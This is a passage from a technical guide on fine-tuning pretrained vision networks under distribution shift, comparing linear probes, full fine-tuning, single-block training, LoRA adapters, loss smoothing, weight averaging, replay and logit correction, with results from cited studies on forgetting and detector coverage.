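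They analysed a simplified network in which a matrix $B$ turns the input $x$ into features and a head $v$ combines them into an output $\hat y = v^\top Bx$. For one example with squared loss, the gradient for the features is

$$\nabla_B\,(\hat y - y)^2 = 2(\hat y - y)\,v\,x^\top$$

The damage happens in four steps:

1. The random head gives wrong outputs, so the error $\hat y - y$ is large even if the features are perfect.
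2. This error is a factor in the gradient for $B$, so training changes the features while the head is still poor.
3. The input $x$ is also a factor, so $B$ changes only along directions that occur in the adaptation data. Its response to all other directions stays the same.
4. Training ends with a head that suits the changed features. Inputs that rely on the unchanged ones now get wrong outputs.

For example, suppose a pedestrian classifier adds up two cues, body outline $x_1$ and reflective clothing $x_2$, and the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$. The old network computes the feature $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the correct head weight is $v = 1$. The new head starts at $v = 2$, and the team's images all come from daytime, when nothing reflects and $x_2 = 0$. Training in small steps lowers $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 1, at $v = 1.82$ and $b_1 = 0.55$. The daytime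 outputs are now correct, but $b_2$ is still 1, so at night reflective clothing counts 1.82 times as much as it should. A linear probe would have changed only $v$, to 1, and given correct outputs by day and night.

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction by tuning networks on six datasets. They measured accuracy on new images from the same six distributions and on ten datasets with different distributions. For instance, they trained one network on satellite images of North America and tested it on images of Africa and Europe.

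| Method | Same distribution as the tuning data | Ten shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Stopping earlier did not solve the problem. Even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe.

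The first column is more relevant to a team that tunes on target data, and in that column full fine-tuning beat the probe. The second column applies to deployment conditions missing from the adaptation data.

### Probe first, then fine-tune

The method in the last row of the table combines the other two. The team fits a linear probe, installs it as the network's last layer, and then trains all the weights. Because the last layer already gives reasonable outputs, the errors passed back to the features are small. On one set of animal photographs, Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188, and fine-tuning after a probe moved them by 0.0011. Fitting the probe adds little computing time.

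This protection helps only if the original features are good. On the North American satellite images, probing first gave 51.8% accuracy, while ordinary fine-tuning gave 56.5%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the features were poor to begin with.

Boursier and Flammarion describe another limit of probing before fine-tuning. If the target task requires a feature that the network lacks, the probe compensates by giving the old features the wrong weights, and fine-tuning starts from those errors. In their simulated task, probing first did not bring the test loss to zero. In their proof, the last layer avoids this problem by training faster than the other layers, so its weights continue to adjust as the new feature develops. Most training software supports this by allowing a separate learning rate for each layer.

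If a team's classes and labelling rules have not changed, it can avoid most of the problem by keeping the old head, which already suits the features. The Munich bicycle detectors had new output layers, so they would be good candidates for probing first.

### One block of layers

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022), Lee, Chen and colleagues trained one block of layers and froze the rest. They argue that a shift often affects only one stage of the processing. Suppose the new sensor transforms every input from $x$ to $Ax$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, and the first layer multiplies its input by $B$. Replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ gives $BA^{-1}Ax = Bx$, so the later layers receive the same values as before and don't need to change. If instead every correct output doubles, doubling the weights of the last layer is enough.

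To apply the method, a team divides the network into four or five blocks, fine-tunes a separate copy for each block, and compares the copies on validation data. The comparison should include one copy with all weights trained.

| Shift | All weights | Best choice | Weights trained in the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | 79.9% | 82.8% | First block |
| New kinds of object in old classes | 79.3% | 81.2% | A middle block |
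| Every label replaced by another | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 92.3% | 95.6% | First (embedding) layer |
| Satellite images from new years and regions | 38.9% | 44.9% | Last three blocks |

The pattern fits the argument, because hospitals differ in lighting, which affects pixels, while regions differ in the shape and spacing of buildings, which later layers represent. Lee and colleagues found that training the first block on corrupted images helped even with one labelled image per class, though its advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as they added target data.

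Training the wrong block can be much worse than training everything. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues simulated shifts by adding noise to the weights of one block at a time. When the noise was in the first block, training that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for training all weights and 33.7% for training only the last layer. When the noise was anywhere else, training all weights came within 0.7 points of training only the noisy part. The case for training a single block is therefore clearest when the sensor or the weather has changed and few labels are available.

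An automatic version avoids the extra training runs. It divides the size of each layer's gradient by the size of its weights and gives layers with a high ratio a higher learning rate. It matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven shifts Lee and colleagues tested. But when every label had changed, it reached only 87.7%, compared with 93.8% from training the last layer alone.

Claims for automatic selection should be tested against other possible selections. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) retrained every combination of three of a classifier's seven layer groups to correct its errors. Results for the 35 combinations differed by only a few tenths of a percentage point, and the paper's claim for its selection method did not hold. The layer with the largest gradients was a good choice but not the best. The errors came from an ordinary test set rather than a distribution shift,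 where the choice of layer can matter more.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes small changes throughout the network. *LoRA* (2021) introduced it for language models. The team freezes a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + sBA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

The rank $r$ is small, often between 1 and 16, and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only $A$, $B$ and the network's last layer. $B$ starts at zero, so the network initially behaves as before. After training, the team can add $sBA$ to $W$ permanently, so the adapted network runs as fast as the old one.

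A rank-$r$ adapter for a $d \times k$ matrix has $r(d+k)$ weights, while the matrix itself has $dk$. For a 384 by 384 matrix and rank 8, that is 6,144 weights instead of 147,456. A small vision transformer has 12 blocks, each with four such matrices for attention and two 384 by 1,536 matrices for the feedforward layers. Adapters on all of them add 12 × (4 × 6,144 + 2 × 15,360) = 663,552 weights, about 3% of the number in the network.

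Training these few weights is often enough. Mai and colleagues found that LoRA averaged 76.5% accuracy on the 19 tasks with 1,000 images each, compared with 70.0% for full fine-tuning and 61.9% for linear probes. Twelve of the 13 other methods they tested for training a small set of weights averaged between 74.7% and 77.6%. With 25,000 to 70,000 training images, training 2–5% of the weights matched full fine-tuning on satellite photographs and computer-drawn scenes and beat it on everyday photographs. The last result suggests that full fine-tuning can erase useful features even when data are plentiful.

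LoRA's rank mattered little in Hergenröther and Orvieto's texture experiments, where varying it from 1 to 16 changed a network's accuracy by at most 1.5 points. LoRA beat full fine-tuning on five of six networks, usually by about 1.7 points. It saved little memory on the network they measured, using 67.5 gigabytes compared with 72.3 for full fine-tuning, but they note that their implementation for that network was probably not fully optimized.

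Adapters may also give more consistent results than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of sonar images, found no reliable difference in average performance between LoRA and full fine-tuning, but results varied about twice as much between training runs with full fine-tuning. This ratio is rough because the study had only three runs of each kind. An earlier analysis based on single runs had concluded that adapters match full fine-tuning only in larger networks, but this difference between network sizes disappeared with repeated runs.

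### Ten labelled radar recordings per activity

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-Supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift* (Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning, adapters and a frozen network on radar recordings of people. A moving body changes the frequency of a radar echo, and a vision network can use an image of these changes over time to tell whether someone is walking, sitting down or falling.

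All three methods started from the same small version of DINOv3, pretrained on photographs. The researchers trained all the weights of one copy on labelled source recordings, trained a second copy through adapters, and left the third unchanged. They then froze all three copies. For each target, they fitted a linear probe to ten labelled recordings per activity and tested it on people whose recordings had not been used to train the probe or choose its settings. They repeated this with ten random selections of recordings in each of five splits, and trained each of the first two copies three times.

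The mildest shift was in age, from 60 people aged 21 to 44 in the source recordings to 35 people aged 45 to 98 in the target recordings. The second was in direction of movement. People moved toward or away from the radar in the source recordings and across its view in the target recordings. Radar measures only speed along its line of sight, so sideways movement produces a compressed pattern. The third shift was to a different dataset, with another radar, frequency, room, processing method and group of people.

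| Shift | Full fine-tuning on source | Frozen network | Adapters trained on source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 82.1% | 64.7% | 77.5% |
| Sideways movement | 81.4% | 38.2% | 83.6% |
| New dataset | 30.9% | 63.9% | 66.9% |

Always guessing the most common activity in the new dataset would have scored 29.4%, so the fully tuned network was hardly better than guessing. The copy that had never learned from radar scored more than twice as much. This is negative transfer, because training on the source removed features that the target needed. A fully tuned ResNet-50, an older design, fell to 33.1%, so the problem was not specific to DINOv3.

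With sideways movement, by contrast, features from photographs were not enough, and training on other radar recordings more than doubled the accuracy. Adapters did well in both cases, but on sideways movement they beat full fine-tuning by only 2.2 points.

The study trained the network's inner layers only on source data and used target data only for the final probe, so the 30.9% measures how much useful information remained in the features after source training. Full fine-tuning on target recordings could have changed those features again. The nearest evidence on such fine-tuning comes from separate tests with training and test recordings from the same dataset. With about 1,700 training recordings in one dataset and 14,000 in the other, full fine-tuning scored 94.0% and 97.9%, adapters 92.8% and 97.4%, and the frozen network 86.4% and 73.3%. The study does not show which method would be best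 for training the inner layers on only 50 target recordings.

The training settings may also have affected the comparison. The researchers trained every tuned network for 60 epochs at the same learning rate, without augmentation. A lower rate might have preserved more of the fully tuned network's features. The type of adapter mattered less. The researchers used a variant called PiSSA, which moves the largest components of $W$ into $BA$ at the start and freezes only the remainder, but ordinary LoRA on the attention matrices alone still reached 80.5% on sideways movement and 65.5% on the new dataset.

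A team's own starting network is like these source-trained copies. If a probe on it does badly after a large shift, the team should also try a probe on the general network from which the starting network was trained. If that probe scores well, the team has a reason to start again from the general network. For a fall detector, the score should also include falls, which the age comparison left out because the older participants had recorded none.

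### Changing the loss gradually

A team that still has source data can also train all the weights but introduce the target gradually. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) use the weighted objective from the previous section, $\alpha\hat R_T + (1-\alpha)\hat R_S$, but raise $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 during the first $\tau$ training steps:

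$$\alpha(k) = \min(k/\tau,\, 1)$$

With $\tau = 1{,}000$, the target loss has a weight of one quarter at step 250 and full weight from step 1,000. Early updates that damage features needed for the source data would raise the source loss, so training tends to avoid them.

Experiments on small images suggest that smoothing concentrates the weight changes in the right layers. The network adapted mainly through its first layer when Patil and colleagues rearranged the pixels, and mainly through its last when they shuffled the labels. These are the layers to train according to Lee and colleagues' argument, but smoothing doesn't require the team to identify them.

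In a more realistic test, the researchers adapted an ImageNet classifier to sketches, paintings and other kinds of picture. Smoothing gave slightly higher accuracy on the new pictures than ordinary fine-tuning and preserved much more accuracy on ImageNet. Using the source loss for only the first 5–25% of training gave much of the improvement on ImageNet. However, in the experiments with rearranged pixels and shuffled labels, spreading the transition over all of training substantially lowered accuracy on the new task. The method also needs extra computation at the start.

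### Learning rate, normalization and augmentation

A poor learning rate can change which method appears best, so each method needs its own learning rate search, as in Harvey and colleagues' comparison. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a text classifier, using 15 runs of each. With the original learning rates, full fine-tuning led by about two points. After the researchers chose a rate for each method on validation data, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%.

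The loss curves show when the learning rate is badly wrong. If the network keeps its old head, the team should record the validation loss before the first update. If the loss jumps above this value and stays there, that suggests the rate is too high. If training and validation loss are both still falling steadily at the end, the rate is too low or the training too short. In the font study, full fine-tuning reached 93.4% after 50 epochs and 95.9% after about 80.

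A growing gap between training and validation loss is a sign of overfitting, but is not on its own a reason to stop training. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification*, the gap stayed narrow with adapters and widened under full fine-tuning, but the fully fine-tuned network's accuracy was still rising after 50 epochs.

Batch-normalization layers can change even when a team has frozen their weights, because in training mode they use the current batch's statistics and update the stored ones. To freeze them completely, the team also has to switch them to deployment mode. Very small batches make the statistics noisy, so the validation loss can jump from one epoch to the next while the training loss stays smooth. To check for this, the team can compute the loss on the same training images in both modes. A large difference suggests that the normalization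 layers are the cause.

Most transformers use layer normalization instead, which has very few weights to train, only learned scales and offsets. Mai and colleagues trained just these weights, about 40,000 of them, and a new last layer, and averaged 74.7% on their 19 tasks. According to *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025), success depends less on the size of the shift than on how well the adaptation data represent the target.

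Augmentation makes random changes to the training images, such as crops, flips or different brightness, to get more variety from a small sample. The changes must not make the label wrong, as a horizontal flip does when it turns a "keep left" sign into "keep right". How strong the augmentation should be depends on which weights the team trains. In *Adapting Multimodal Foundation Models for Few-Shot Learning* (2025), strong augmentation lowered the accuracy of linear probes but raised that of LoRA. With a linear probe, the network is frozen and cannot learn to ignore the added variation.

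Augmentation is probably too strong if the training loss levels off well above the validation loss and accuracy is poor. A small gap in this direction is normal, because augmented images are harder than the originals. Augmentation is probably too weak if the training loss approaches zero while the validation loss rises. For transformers, Mai and colleagues also recommend randomly skipping blocks during training at a rate of 0.1, which improved every method they tested on small samples.

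### Choices by amount of data and kind of shift

The table gives a first choice for each situation. Its boundaries are approximate, because no single study has compared all these methods across all these conditions. It is worth comparing the first choice with a linear probe and full fine-tuning in every case, then making the final choice on validation data from the target conditions.

| Labelled target data | New sensor, weather or lighting | New kinds of object in old classes | New classes or labelling rules | Several changes at once |
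|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 images per class | First block | Linear probes on several layers | Last layer | Probes on the starting network and on the general network behind it |
| About 1,000 images in total | First block or adapters | Adapters or a later block | Probe, then adapters | Adapters on all layers |
| 10,000 images or more | Adapters or full fine-tuning | Adapters or full fine-tuning | Probe, then full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, with loss smoothing if source data are available |

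## What fine-tuning loses outside the data it was tuned on

Fine-tuning a depth estimator for the night can make it much worse by day. Upadhyay tested this with MonoDepth2, a network that estimates distances from camera images, trained on KITTI's daytime drives. Performance was measured by relative error, the average of $|\hat d - d|/d$ for estimated distance $\hat d$ and true distance $d$. Before fine-tuning, the error was 0.115 on KITTI, or 11.5% of the true distance on average, and 0.322 on night scenes from a driving simulator. Fine-tuning on night scenes lowered the night error to 0.263 but raised the KITTI error to 0.462. Fine-tuning on fog or rain also improved results in those conditions and worsened them on KITTI. With fog, for example, the fog error fell from 0.301 to 0.203, and the KITTI error rose to 0.397.

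A network fine-tuned on nighttime images can get worse at the daytime images it originally learned from, which researchers call forgetting. The fine-tuning loss measures error only on the new examples, so training doesn't penalize an update that ruins the daytime estimates as long as it improves the nighttime ones.

Some of the drop in daytime performance probably comes from tuning on simulated images rather than from tuning on dark ones. The night-tuned network did slightly better than the original on simulated fog (0.288 against 0.301) and rain (0.272 against 0.281), which suggests it had partly adapted to the look of simulated images. Tuning on real night recordings might reduce daytime performance less.

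### Objects the new task has no name for

Fine-tuning can also make a detector stop detecting objects outside its new task's classes. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned general detectors for three narrow jobs, to find 22 kinds of tabletop object, 22 kinds of car part and damage, and three kinds of blood cell. Each job had 247 labelled images, 185 of them for training. They then returned to COCO's everyday photographs and checked whether the detectors still put boxes on 21,861 objects that were outside all three jobs' classes.

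They call their measure coverage. For an overlap threshold $\tau$, it is

$$C_\tau = \frac{\text{objects that at least one of the top 300 boxes overlaps with IoU} \ge \tau}{\text{all objects outside the new vocabulary}}$$

The class label on the box doesn't affect coverage. If a photograph contains four such objects and the best boxes overlap them by 0.9, 0.75, 0.6 and 0.3, coverage is 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 50% at 0.7.

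All four detector designs lost coverage. The table shows the results of tuning all the weights on the tabletop images, averaged where there were repeated runs.

| Detector | mAP on tabletop images after tuning | Coverage at IoU 0.5, before → after | Points lost at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 84.8 | 95.10% → 85.14% | 17.7 |
| OWLv2 | 79.8 | 97.96% → 78.00% | 52.2 |
| RF-DETR | 91.0 | 98.46% → 97.17% | 5.1 |
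| YOLOX | 80.7 | 92.09% → 82.34% | 12.9 |

Fine-tuning raised OWLv2's mAP on the tabletop images from 63.8 to 79.8, a success by the usual test, but its coverage at IoU 0.7 fell from 90.06% to 37.82%. Its five training runs differed widely, losing between 9.5% and 33.9% of their original coverage at IoU 0.5. The other three detectors lost more coverage on car parts than on tabletop objects. The largest loss in the study was 63.4 points at IoU 0.7, for YOLOX on blood cells.

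OWLv2 identifies classes from text, so Bui and colleagues could also check whether it still named the old objects correctly. Its average precision on them fell from 55.64 to 7.17, a much steeper drop than in coverage. Most objects still had a box, but usually with the wrong name or a poor score. The other three detectors had received new output layers and could no longer name the old classes.

YOLOX still proposed many of the missing boxes, but ranked them too low to be counted. It proposes 8,400 boxes per image, and the measure counts only the 300 with the highest scores. Counting all 8,400 reduced the loss at IoU 0.5 from 10.5 points to 0.8 on the tabletop task and from 17.8 to 2.4 on car parts. A system that can process more boxes could therefore recover part of the loss. At IoU 0.7, a third to a half of the loss remained even with all the boxes counted, because the boxes had moved.

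Labelling every object in the adaptation images would probably not prevent most of the drop in performance outside the tuning data. If a dog appears in a training image without a label, the training loss penalizes every box on the dog, which may teach the detector to treat unlabelled objects as background. Bui and colleagues tested whether this explains the drop by leaving such regions out of the training loss whenever the original detector was confident that they contained an object. That recovered only 4.6% to 15.7% of the drop at IoU 0.5, or up to 23% when they also protected a later stage of Faster R-CNN.

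In a test with finer categories, the detectors' coverage after fine-tuning fell by 2.8 to 9.3 points on 61 categories from their original training, but rose by 2.5 to 4.5 points on 691 categories they had never been trained to find. The test photographs came from the old distribution, so the study measures forgetting well, but a team concerned about unexpected objects in its own scenes still needs to draw boxes around some of them to measure coverage there.

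### Why the new test set cannot show the loss

A network affects its test score only through its outputs on the test images. Two networks with the same outputs on all 62 held-out tabletop images get the same mAP, recall and calibration error, even if their outputs on street photographs differ. The test labels also include no objects outside the new vocabulary, so a box on such an object counts as a false alarm or not at all. No formula can calculate coverage on other kinds of image from the tabletop test without an assumption that links them to the tabletop images.

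In Bui and colleagues' experiments with YOLOX on car parts, two recipes both reached 18.16 mAP, but coverage at IoU 0.7 was 61.13% with the first and 72.50% with the second. The first recipe penalized distance from the old weights during training. The second averaged the old and new weights after training, and its figure was read from a curve through several measured mixtures rather than measured on a separate network. This was the widest gap among the pairs they compared.

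In-domain accuracy can still be correlated with coverage, but the correlation may have the wrong sign. Among YOLOX networks with different numbers of frozen layers, the one with the higher mAP had the higher coverage in only 12% to 21% of pairs. For RF-DETR, the two measures were almost unrelated. A team that needs to know the coverage has to measure it, which takes one evaluation before fine-tuning and one after. (The section on the acceptance test discusses coverage as a condition of release.)

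### Small changes can cause large losses

Training only a few weights does not reliably prevent forgetting. In *Adapt, But Don't Forget*, Khan, Ganeriwala and colleagues (2025) trained a lane detector on CULane, a set of urban road images, and then tuned different parts of it for two other datasets. CurveLanes shows roads with more bends, and AssistTaxi shows airport taxiways, which have a single center line. The table gives F1 scores for one version of the detector.

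| Weights trained | CurveLanes | CULane after tuning on CurveLanes | AssistTaxi | CULane after tuning on AssistTaxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 80.4 | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 1,315 offsets in the output head | 71.0 | 78.6 | 21.2 | 19.2 |
| Whole output head (430,000) | 76.4 | 74.0 | 76.9 | 5.1 |
| All (11.8 million) | 80.0 | 68.7 | 94.5 | 16.3 |

When the network was fine-tuned on CurveLanes, training fewer weights helped preserve the old skill. When it was fine-tuned on taxiway images, changing 1,315 parameters lowered its score on city roads by 61 points and barely improved performance on the new task. The detector starts from a set of template lines, and on city roads the useful ones lie towards the sides of the image. Khan and colleagues explain that the taxiway images shift the thresholds towards the central templates and away from the side ones. Training the whole network preserved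 slightly more of the old skill than training only the head, perhaps because the head alone no longer had to compensate for unsuitable features.

Bui and colleagues found no general rule for detectors either. In three of their seven series of experiments, training the most layers was not the most damaging choice. For Faster R-CNN on car parts, freezing the backbone, the part that computes the image features, reduced coverage at IoU 0.7 by 37.0 points, while training the whole network reduced it by 30.1.

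The distance between the old and new data is a rough guide to how much accuracy fine-tuning loses on the old data. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tuned ImageNet classifiers on sketches, artworks and other variants of ImageNet. They measured distance by optimal transport, the least total movement needed to turn one dataset's features into the other's. Accuracy on ImageNet generally fell further when the new dataset was more distant. This pattern may not hold for detectors, since Bui and colleagues could not rank their three domains in a way that predicted the loss for every detector design.

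Training a network on a larger and more varied dataset does not guarantee that it will stay accurate on other data after fine-tuning. Of the networks Hwang and colleagues tested, those first trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned images, generally did best on the ImageNet variants before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on one variant, they lost the most accuracy on the others. The researchers think the small size of many of the tuning datasets contributed to this loss.

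### Averaging old and new weights

The cheapest remedy needs no further training. If the team has kept the old weights $\theta_0$, it can mix them with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\beta = \beta\,\theta_0 + (1-\beta)\,\theta_1$$

WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks into a single network of the usual size and speed. This works because a fine-tuned network usually stays close to its starting point, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless network.

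Moving the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ a small fraction $\beta$ of the way back to the original weights $\theta_0$ can undo much of the damage on the old data while giving up little of the improvement on the new data. Suppose that along the line between the two sets of weights, the old loss is lowest at $\theta_0$, the new loss is lowest at $\theta_1$, and each grows with the square of the distance from its minimum. The move then gives up a fraction $\beta^2$ of the improvement and leaves a fraction $(1-\beta)^2$ of the damage. With $\beta = 0.25$, the team gives up 6% of the improvement and undoes 44% of the damage. With $\beta = 0.5$, it gives up 25% and undoes 75%.

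The results of Bui and colleagues fit the simple model for small steps. Mixing in a quarter of the old network raised coverage for all three detectors on both tasks, and lowered in-domain mAP by at most 2.47 points, and by less than one point in four of the six cases. Larger steps lowered mAP much more than the model predicts. On the tabletop task, YOLOX scored 80.0 mAP with a quarter of the old network, 66.6 with half and 24.2 with three quarters.

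The best share depends on how large an average drop in mAP is acceptable. It was 25% when the researchers allowed a drop of one point, about 15% when they allowed 0.25 points, and 36% when they allowed five points. Since testing a mixture takes only an evaluation, a team can try ten and choose according to its own allowance.

The mixture should include the stored means and variances of the normalization layers. In YOLOX, mixing them accounted for about a third of the recovered coverage on one task and more than half on the other. Re-estimating them on deployment images instead, as described in the section on unlabelled data, gave about the same in-domain accuracy but 2.2 to 3.5 points less coverage at IoU 0.5.

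*The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with averaging for image classifiers, using the vision-language model CLIP tuned on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | CLIP before tuning | Fine-tuned | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.4 | 74.9 | 70.2 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs, same classes) | 56.5 | 63.8 | 61.1 |
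| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and so on) | 68.8 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that mislead classifiers) | 32.7 | 22.5 | 32.6 |
| Eight other datasets, average | 59.3 | 57.2 | 60.4 |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy on new photographs that resembled the tuning data but reduced it on artworks and misleading photographs. Averaging restored nearly all the lost accuracy on the misleading photographs but only about a third of it on the artworks. The averaged network did better than both networks it came from on the eight other datasets, but averaging lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.7 points.

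Other results suggest that averaging loses no accuracy on the tuning data. For a version of CLIP that divides images into smaller patches, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* lists ImageNet accuracy of 81.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 81.7% for averaging, while mean accuracy over four shifted test sets rises from 59.1% to 64.4%. However, these figures come from two earlier papers, so the averaged network may have started from a better fine-tuned one. Chopra and colleagues compared both methods in one set of experiments, so their results are a safer guide to how much accuracy averaging loses.

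Averaging the old and fine-tuned weights is a poor choice when the old network performs badly on the new task. On the wildlife-camera images of iWildCam, the original CLIP had an F1 score of only 8.7. Fine-tuning raised it to 47.2, but an equal mixture scored 38.6, and even the best mixture reached only 44.8. On cameras at new locations, it scored 33.1 against 35.6 for plain fine-tuning, so the old weights did not improve robustness either. But on satellite images, a mixture of 10% old and 90% fine-tuned weights beat plain fine-tuning on both the familiar and the shifted test.

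The L2-SP penalty, an alternative to averaging, keeps the weights near their old values during training. Bui and colleagues compared the two methods at equal in-domain accuracy. The penalty gave better coverage in 22 of 24 comparisons using Faster R-CNN but in none of the 24 using YOLOX, so trying both is worthwhile if a team has the resources for the extra training runs.

### Replaying old data

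Replay means mixing some of the old training examples into the new ones. It uses the weighted objective from earlier, $\alpha\hat R_T + (1-\alpha)\hat R_S$, and keeps $\alpha$ below 1 until the end of training, whereas loss smoothing drops the old data partway through. With replay, an update that worsens performance on the old data raises the loss, and later updates can correct it.

Bui and colleagues report that replay followed by averaging did better than averaging alone. Combining them requires a training run and some of the original data, and a team that bought or downloaded its starting network may not have that data.

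The old labels also have to suit the new task. Suppose a team adds a class for electric scooters and replays old street scenes where scooters are unlabelled. Training on those scenes teaches the detector that scooters are background. The team can label the scooters in the replayed images or leave those regions out of the loss. If the annotation rules have changed, the team also has to relabel the affected objects, or replay will train the detector on both the old and new rules.

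A team without the old data can use the old network as a substitute. One method, learning without forgetting, runs the old network on the new images and trains the new network to give similar outputs for the old classes. Another, elastic weight consolidation, estimates which weights mattered most for the old task and penalizes changes to them more heavily. Hwang and colleagues got their best overall results by averaging four networks: the original, an ordinarily fine-tuned one, and one from each of these methods. This requires three training runs, and a linear probe outperformed this averaging for the networks pretrained on LAION-2B.

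### A separate branch for each condition

A network cannot forget what it learned if its old weights never change. Khan and colleagues kept their original lane detector unchanged and trained a new branch, a copy of its later layers, for each new dataset. All the branches share the early layers. A small classifier, called the router, sends each image to the branch for the most similar dataset.

With CULane as the source and the smallest version of the detector, the score on city roads stayed at 79.1. Branches that copied only the last two parts of the network scored 76.6 on CurveLanes and 86.6 on taxiways, compared with 79.0 and 92.8 for fully separate networks. Together they needed 6.8 million weights instead of 16.7 million. The router chose the right dataset for at least 99.6% of images and added 0.31 milliseconds to a processing time of 9.82 milliseconds.

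Small branches are not always enough. When training started from the taxiway detector, branches of the same size scored only 30.4 on CULane and 6.0 on CurveLanes, because the shared layers had learned too little about ordinary roads. Copying more of the network raised both scores above 71 but used 96% as many weights as separate networks. Each added condition also requires more storage and more testing.

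The router's accuracy may be lower in normal use. It had to distinguish three datasets with different scenes, whereas a car at dusk passes gradually from one condition to another. It also assigns every image to one of the known datasets, so an image of a snowy road would go to whichever branch seemed the closest match. A team should test borderline cases and decide how to handle images that fit no branch.

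Sometimes a clock, a light sensor or the system's location is enough to identify the condition, so the system needs no router. If a vehicle used the depth estimator equally by day and by night, and Upadhyay's figures applied, the average relative error would be 0.219 with the original network and 0.363 with the night-tuned one. Switching between them would reduce it to 0.189.

### When the old classes are only outscored

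After fine-tuning, a classifier may seem to have forgotten a class that it can still recognize. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tuned ImageNet classifiers on artworks and sketches from only half of the classes, then tested them on artworks and sketches from all the classes. Accuracy on the tuned classes rose from 23.5% to 81.3%, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 23.8% to 3.5%.

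Fine-tuning had not degraded the features for the absent classes. When the classifier could choose only among those classes, its accuracy was higher than before fine-tuning. The problem was in the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. Fine-tuning had raised the logits of the tuned classes relative to the others, because no training image was labeled with an absent class.

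For example, suppose the network was fine-tuned on "guitar" but not on "violin" or "trumpet". A picture of a violin gets logits of 7 for guitar, 5 for violin and 2 for trumpet. The network still ranks violin above trumpet, but it answers "guitar". Adding a constant $\gamma = 3$ to the logit of every absent class raises violin to 8 and trumpet to 5, so the network correctly answers "violin".

If $\gamma$ is too large, guitars become violins. Mai and colleagues tried two ways of choosing it without any images of the absent classes.

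| Classifier | Tuned classes | Absent classes |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5% | 23.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3% | 3.5% |
| $\gamma$ from the average gap between logits | 80.3% | 30.5% |
| $\gamma$ from a rehearsal with some tuned classes left out | 60.1% | 54.0% |

The first method lowered performance on the tuned classes by one point and raised performance on the absent classes above its original level. The second was more balanced but lowered performance on the tuned classes by 21 points. The better choice depends on how often the absent classes occur in deployment. The result held over a wide range of learning rates with plain stochastic gradient descent, but only at low learning rates with Adam, a popular alternative that adapts its step sizes.

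A team can check for this problem by measuring accuracy on labelled test examples of the old classes twice, once with all classes allowed as predictions and once with only the old ones. If accuracy has not fallen in the second test, correcting the logits may be enough. If it has fallen in both, the features have probably changed, and the team needs one of the other remedies.

This correction does not restore the coverage that detectors lose, because coverage depends on which 300 boxes rank highest, and rescaling all the scores leaves their order unchanged. The correction also cannot help if the team has discarded the network's old output layer, since the old classes then have no logits to correct.

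### When the old conditions never return

Forgetting matters only for data that the network will have to process again. The detectors on the Munich bicycle, for instance, do not need to work from the roof of a car. Mai and colleagues needed their classifiers to recognize all the classes in the new style, but not to remain good at ordinary photographs. In such cases, preserving the old performance may reduce accuracy on the new data for no benefit.

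If the old conditions do return, their frequency decides whether the exchange is worthwhile. Let $G$ be the reduction in average error on the new data, $L$ the increase on the old data, and $w$ the share of new data in deployment. The fine-tuned network has the lower average error if

$$wG > (1-w)L, \qquad \text{that is, if } w > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

For the depth estimator, $G = 0.322 - 0.263 = 0.059$ and $L = 0.462 - 0.115 = 0.347$, so fine-tuning lowers the average error only if night scenes make up more than 85% of its use. The average may also be the wrong criterion if errors in the old conditions are more dangerous, for example because the vehicle drives faster by day.

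The gain $G$ can be negative. Bui and colleagues prepared another task, with 20 everyday classes that the original detector already handled well. Fine-tuning on the small training set lowered its score from 74.2 to 55.3 mAP, so there was no gain to offset any forgetting.

A team can easily overlook conditions that will return. For example, a camera may record an empty loading bay for a month and later record people in it. The team should therefore list the conditions and objects that may occur in deployment but are missing from the adaptation data, and test the network on them before and after fine-tuning. Existing source test sets will often cover some of them. The old weights are worth keeping even when nothing on the list seems important, because they take little storage and the team can return to them, or average them with the fine-tuned weights, if the old conditions come back.

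## Why validation loss and the acceptance metric disagree

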